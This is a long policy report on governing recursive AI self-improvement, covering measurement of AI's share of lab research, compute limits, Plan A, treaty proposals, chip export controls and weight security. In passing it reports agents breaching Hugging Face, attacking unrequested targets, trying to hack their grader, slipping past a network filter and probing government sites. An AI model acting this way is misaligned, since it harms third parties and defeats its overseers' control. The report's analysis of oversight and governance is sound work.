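# Governing recursive AI self-improvement when capabilities spread and checking is decentralised

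## What recursive self-improvement is and what controlling it would take

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the generation after them. It is "full" when the work can go on without humans, and partial until then. Partial self-improvement is already happening, as companies that train the most capable models use them to write code, run experiments and trace faults in the training of the next ones. Governments, developers and outside researchers disagree about how far this will go, whether anyone could control it and what people would have to give up to control it.

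A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Training, inference and researchers' experiments all use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and much of AI research consists of improving it. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the few developers that make them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

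### Good's argument, and what people confuse with it

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could. The better machine could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

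Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, progress slows down even without human involvement. The loop can also stall for lack of inputs that better software can't supply, such as chips for experiments or fresh data. On this account, whether an explosion happens depends on quantities that have to be measured, though Good treated it as a matter of logic.

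People use "recursive self-improvement" to refer to three different claims. The mildest, which hardly anyone disputes, is that AI helps with AI research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as Mint reported.

Under full automation, AI systems would choose the research questions, run the experiments and build the next AI system, while people would at most watch. Cunningham and colleagues consider research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that a laboratory might still keep its human researchers because of regulation or habits that are slow to change.

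Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress gets faster through AI's own contribution, without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. This can happen only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the next gain slows it down. Automating every job in a laboratory would not produce such acceleration if ideas ran out quickly enough, and acceleration could occur while a fixed human staff still chose the problems.

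Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, uses illustrative numbers to show how much the gain from adding AI researchers could vary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a laboratory with human researchers gains about 400 per cent in algorithmic efficiency a year. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by ten and discoveries kept pace, the yearly gain would be 4,000 per cent. If the humans were already finding most of what was practical to find, it might be 800 per cent, or only 480.

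Companies disagree about which of these claims the term covers. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic's statement that "we are not there yet" is therefore compatible with Thickstun's view that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for some time.

### How much of the research AI does

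In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of Claude's part in its research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people did these tasks and how far AI took part, and a separate Claude model graded the results on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and a human only supervises. In August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

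OpenAI used a different yardstick in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, people intervened at least once in more than half. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

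Nobody can rank the two companies on these figures, because Anthropic reports a share of tasks and OpenAI a milestone of ability. An agent that runs all night on a bad idea also adds as much to the count of agent-workdays as one that finds something. Both companies grade themselves, partly using AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds no systematic reporting by frontier laboratories on how much of their research AI does. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

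Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing organisation METR, estimated what such an increase in code implies for research. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he finds that each researcher's effective output more than doubles. He presents this as his own opinion, and colleagues disagree with it.

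So far, AI is worst at choosing what to work on. In one experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

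A second test measured something closer to research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestions of the best April 2026 model better than the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models improved on this measure, but the first set was chosen to contain only human mistakes.

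The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over eleven weeks. It found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite index of benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, an uncertain figure, and judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

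METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the earlier years may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as fast.

Even so, a large gain in each person's productivity can mean only a doubling of the company's rate of progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the gain needed for that doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so if methods alone speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for progress to double. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments.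 If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Because the easy discoveries are made first, keeping up the new pace takes a further speedup, and she guesses that the total is around ten times. Each step rests on an assumption, and she calls the result very uncertain.

The assessment also showed how far a company's account of its own progress can differ from outside readings of the evidence. Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed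 with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration then under way.

So by late 2026 AI was helping a great deal with AI research, at least at Anthropic, but had not fully automated it. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", as Mint reported. It was still unclear whether acceleration had become self-sustaining. One doubling of the pace, while compute was also growing, does not show that it had, and Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that the feedback was still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it was strengthening.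 Better measurement may be slow to come. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Ideas, chips and public goods

Whether anyone can control this process depends on the kind of good they would have to control. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it gets in the way of another's. A chip is rival because no other laboratory can train a model on it while one laboratory is doing so. A training method is non-rival because any number of laboratories can use it at once. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it through secrecy, law or security. A chip is excludable because its owner can keep it in a locked building. A good that is neither rival nor excludable, such as a published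 theorem, is a pure public good.

Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this distinction in his 1990 paper *Endogenous Technological Change*. An idea is expensive to discover but costs almost nothing to reuse. A profit-seeking firm will pay for the discovery only if it can keep competitors from using it until the firm has earned the money back. Firms do pay for research, so their ideas must be excludable to some extent. Romer therefore classed technology as non-rival and partly excludable, which places it between a private good and a public good.

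AI research fits this description closely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explaining that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The ideas are non-rival if reading about them would speed up a competitor, and excludable for now if Anthropic can withhold them.

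It is excludable only temporarily, because others can obtain it in many ways. Researchers change employers and take their knowledge with them, and a competitor may discover the same method independently. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the learned parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Others sell access and keep the parameters secret, but a customer can still use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities. Automation adds another route. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models.

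The spread of ideas, models and capabilities from the developers that first had them is called diffusion. It makes "public good" a matter of degree. A method is close to private property when only a dozen people in one building know it, and becomes a pure public good when it is published. The measured gap between leaders and followers gives some idea of how long that spread takes. However, using an idea or a stolen model still requires chips, which are rival goods.

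### What a controller could do

A government, a company or a group of either has three means of control. It can keep ideas from others, ration an input, or observe what developers do.

Keeping ideas from others requires secrecy, security against theft, and rules on who may have a model or its parameters. Copying weakens all three, because a single leak can give an idea to every competitor at once, and nobody can take it back.

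Compute is the natural input to ration, since chips are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and plug in. But rationing chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because the same number of chips yields a more capable model each year. Limiting only one use of compute may also leave the total nearly unchanged. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the allocation of chips to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

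Verification means observing conduct to check whether a developer or a state does what it says or what a rule requires. This report calls checking a model's answers "checking outputs" to keep the two separate. Hard-to-see deployment weakens verification because a copied model can run on private machines or rented servers that inspectors don't know about. Training is not much easier to observe. Anthropic argues that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that anyone who secretly continues while others pause could take the lead.

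Under decentralised verification, many parties, such as states, public institutes, auditors and cloud providers, share the work of checking what everyone trains and runs, and each sees only part of it. A cloud provider may know how many chips a customer rents without knowing what they are used for, and an auditor may read all of a company's records without learning that it has a second data centre abroad. The system works only if somebody can combine what the parties know.

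Verification matters most for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one laboratory alone would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

A developer might not hold back voluntarily, partly because of external costs, meaning harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. OpenAI stood to gain from the models, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. When others bear such costs, a developer has too little reason to spend money on preventing them, even if its staff are decent people.

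There are four views of what to do. The first is to slow frontier development by limiting compute. The second is to keep the present leaders ahead and restrict what spreads from them. The third, held by those who think capabilities will spread anyway, is to accept the spread and strengthen defences. The fourth is to make developers liable for harm and rely on many independent checkers. The choice among them depends on five disputed questions: how quickly ideas and capabilities leave the leading laboratory, how quickly the cost of a given capability falls, how much compute self-improvement needs, whether outsiders can check what developers train and deploy, and who pays when someone misuses the result.

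## The case for slowing the frontier by limiting compute

Advocates of a slowdown focus on chips rather than ideas because nobody can recall a training method once competitors know it, whereas a large stock of chips stays where its owner put it. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that governments could control the chips because only a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design them, and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, can make them. Most of the chips already sold sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. A foreign government can therefore find these data centres much more easily than it can find out what a laboratory's researchers know.

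The advocates want to give alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, time to catch up with capabilities. They disagree about how much the slowdown should depend on controlling chips. Some would count chips or cap training directly. Others would limit how fast companies improve their models and use chip controls mainly to stop China from overtaking.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

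On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this request by presenting it as a demand to slow down now.

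OpenAI supported the letter on the same terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company's statement that AI may eventually speed up frontier development so much that the world will need to pace it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks preparation must begin before then. Otherwise, he argues, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or coordinate by much worse means.

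By September Amodei no longer thought having the option was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow down now, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation to support this.

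Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them about such behaviour. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe the failures they want to prevent, and he believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

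His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
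3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies continue training models but take long enough to align and safeguard them, and the evaluators confirm that they have done so. The plan therefore limits developers' pace without setting a fixed cap on compute. It deals with chips mainly in relation to China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

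Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised evaluators the same access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk also endorsed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

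In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier development generally. Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this too weak. He thinks Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to set an example of safety, and that the standard it sets is still "woefully inadequate".

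### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for controlling chips is Plan A, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is written as a scenario, but its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation and says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments.

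The scenario begins when the US government concludes that it can't control AI development while racing China. The US proposes a joint system of regulation, and China agrees in 2029. Neither government trusts the other, so the terms are meant to protect each side even if the other tries to cheat.

The two governments start with new chips. They order the few companies and factories that make them to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check. They then look for chips already in use by checking large data centres' electricity use and manufacturers' sales records. Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A but is not one of its authors, reports their estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Finally, the governments move the chips into licensed data centres that auditors from both countries can inspect. The monitoring equipment does not exist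 yet, and Alexander says it would take a year or two to get ready.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another essay on Alexander's blog, describes the rules businesses would face. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need further permission to resell them. Eventually, the chips would carry cryptographic software that would let either the United States or China stop them from running.

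Training would take place only in audited clusters that both governments could monitor. The governments would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together, while existing companies went on training models and selling access to them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) summarises the timetable as a pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and a restart in 2040. So a capability level triggers the pause, and the two governments decide when to apply it. During the pause, very large numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Other AIs would monitor them, and network connections would be so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades.

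Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing but controls where they go and what people do with them, while the governments try to hold back improvements in algorithms. In the online discussion of the announcement, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve. He guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues against going as slowly as possible, because control through compute will probably weaken with time. Arms treaties tend to collapse. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited Russian and American nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss could also support a secret project. The paper estimates that such a project would have about one thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories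 had before the deal, and would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. Alexander writes that a deal that relies on inspection becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous model on the hardware of an ordinary university department. So even by their supporters' account, limits on compute can gain a few decades at most.

### A treaty that also restricts research

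Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. These limits would apply once the agreement was in force, without waiting for anything further to go wrong, and would last until development could continue without the risks of extinction, international conflict and misuse.

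Capping training compute is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with it. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty therefore restricts several kinds of research. It covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or more efficient. It also covers work on training across scattered machines or on ordinary consumer hardware, which would help people evade controls that rely on counting large clusters. The other restricted areas are AI paradigms other than machine learning and advances in making AI chips.

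The draft treaty is therefore partly an attempt to control ideas, although limiting compute was attractive because ideas are so hard to control. Plan A would instead make research transparent, so that no company could hide a breakthrough. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic objected that somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they found. A defender of the plan replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' claims about safety, though he was open to stricter rules if they had political support.

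Another participant pointed out a weakness in the critic's alternative. If both governments watched each other's researchers and learned of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, and counting chips would no longer reveal the cheating. Keeping the algorithm secret would stop everyone else from using it, but the two governments could still break the treaty as easily as before. The objection seems sound, and Plan A has a similar weakness because both plans depend on nobody finding such an algorithm soon.

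### Thresholds first, then moving resources

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes technological progress, accept part of this case. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues write that the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this automation would speed up capability gains or whether it would bring severe risks, and they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

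If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would do it in two steps. The first is to specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The second, if a developer crosses one, is for the government to give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Companies would keep using their chips, but for work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. A general halt would stop useful work as well as dangerous work, and they also fear that a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

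Their recommendations for the present are meant to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They want companies to publish more about how AI is advancing and how much of their own research is automated, but they oppose making this a legal duty. They would reserve legal requirements for risk management, serious incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes some of these requirements. Developers would have to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They also want faster work on verification technology and a longer American lead over China, which they think would give the United States more time and more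 influence in negotiations.

A threshold is hard to apply because someone has to notice when a developer crosses it. People already disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A government threshold would raise the same dispute, with much more money at stake.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models, which it was preparing for release. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.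 Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. This time the company gave no restart date, but said it had to be confident that additional safeguards were in place before it resumed.

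The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop valuable work at short notice when its managers are alarmed, but they are much weaker evidence that it would show restraint under competition. Each company decided on its own to pause after failures in its own systems, and neither made its pause depend on what the other did. The August pauses lasted weeks, which is too short to test whether a company would hold back while a competitor drew ahead. Pausing one line of work also does not limit compute, because a company can use the chips for other models, as OpenAI largely did when it restricted work on Astra.

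### The danger of slowing alone

The main objection to all these proposals is that a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Anthropic accepts this objection, and wrote in its June essay that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. It thinks a credible pause requires several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and to agree beforehand what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. The inspections and trust needed for other arms agreements took decades to build, and Anthropic doubts there is that much time.

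Those who favour limits on compute reply that this is a reason to slow down together. Alexander thinks China could accept Plan A because it shares some of the American worries and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But the United States has a reason to refuse, because as the leader it would lose the most from a tie. Alexander answers that a race both sides might lose to an uncontrolled AI is worse than a tie even for the leader, but this will persuade only those who already take that risk seriously.

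A further reply is that slowing the leader also slows those who copy it. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. But both of those periods are judgements Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, and the 81 per cent is the value that makes them consistent in the model. The calculation therefore shows how the reply could be right but isn't independent evidence for it. Even in the model, a leader that stays stopped eventually loses its lead.

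Amodei would protect the lead by denying China advanced chips while democratic countries slow down. This would make the slowdown safer for the United States but an agreement with China harder to reach. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a blog post on the reactions to his essay, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

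The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government calls the China-US AI Dialogue. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel could help each government learn of an accident in the other country's laboratories, but Plan A and the MIRI treaty would require both governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

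## The case for keeping the lead and restricting what spreads

Supporters of this view would rather not depend on an agreement with a rival. They want the present leaders to stay ahead, which mostly means the United States ahead of China, and both ahead of smaller groups that might misuse AI. Nobody can keep an idea secret for ever, but making copying harder slows it down. The leaders would use the time gained to make their systems safe and prepare defences.

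In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" that begins when a developer with a great deal of compute reaches a dangerous capability and ends when developers with much less can reproduce it. As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach a given capability, even if the first never shares its model. But cheaper training also lets the leader build a better model for the same money. By the time a small company reaches the dangerous capability, the leader may have a stronger model that it can use to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Heim and Pilz warn that this may fail in biology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

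In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead also makes the leader safer. In a close race, he argues, each side would abandon caution for fear that the other would reach superintelligence first, whereas a comfortable lead would leave room for error. A lead helps in this way only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and the leader might prefer to use it to get further ahead.

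### Keeping AI from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for AI non-proliferation, comparing it to the rules that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading. They fear that if AI systems that can do the work of hackers and virologists were widely available, rogue actors such as terrorists could cause a catastrophe with far less skill than they need today. They propose keeping advanced chips from these actors, protecting model parameters and research secrets from theft, and building safeguards into the models themselves. Some of the time gained would be used to make society more resilient.

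Some proponents of restriction consider it implausible that security could keep secrets from a superpower, but security that a foreign intelligence service can get past may still stop a criminal gang. However, if a government or company abroad builds an equally capable model and publishes its parameters, the gang can download them. Keeping AI from rogue actors therefore depends partly on what rival states allow.

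### Chips

Export controls on chips limit what a competitor can do with an idea, though they don't stop anyone from copying it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The newer Blackwell chips remained banned. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials hoped sales of older chips would slow China's efforts to make its own while preserving the American lead.

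The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, independent testers had to check the chips, and those passing through the United States faced a 25 per cent tariff, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. The Chinese government then held up most of the trade. By May ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy but reportedly pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China,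 but gave no reason.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia imported large numbers of American chips and sold computing time to customers in China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers will need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 H200s on Nvidia's published specifications. Exports of some advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences.

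The rule may face a legal challenge. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips mattered. But The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, which quotes him, also describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, the controls have made it harder, but not impossible, for Chinese developers to get advanced chips.

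### Stolen models, leaked methods and distillation

Anyone who steals a finished model's weights, or parameters, avoids the whole cost of training it. While developing Astra, OpenAI introduced stronger protection and encryption of weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said that meeting the new standards in its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Security therefore slows the leader too, and helps it stay ahead only if it slows copiers more.

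The US government briefly tried to control model weights by law. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that officials would normally refuse licences for exports to countries outside a list of friendly ones. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, which leaves the protection of weights largely to the developers.

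Research methods are harder to protect than model weights, because a company can encrypt its weights, but employees who leave still know its methods. Developers can publish less and tell fewer people how the whole system works. Fist and colleagues would mainly withhold recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. They think frontier companies in the United States and China already understand most general technical measures of AI progress, so publishing those measures would do little to change who is ahead.

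Distillation requires only a customer's access. Developers can forbid it in their terms of use, look for accounts that send suspiciously many questions, and limit how much any customer may ask. OpenAI also hides the full reasoning its models write before answering, so that competitors can't use it as training data. These measures can't stop distillation completely while a developer sells answers to the public.

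### Restricting the most dangerous capabilities

A developer can go further and sell a dangerous capability only to people it has vetted. OpenAI did this with Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the strongest features would go to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, access would then widen to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

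OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Red provides specialised models for authorised attacks that test a system's security. OpenAI checks applicants' identities and monitors what they do. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports the results of an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue, barely more than the 1.5 per cent it completed with its normal safeguards.

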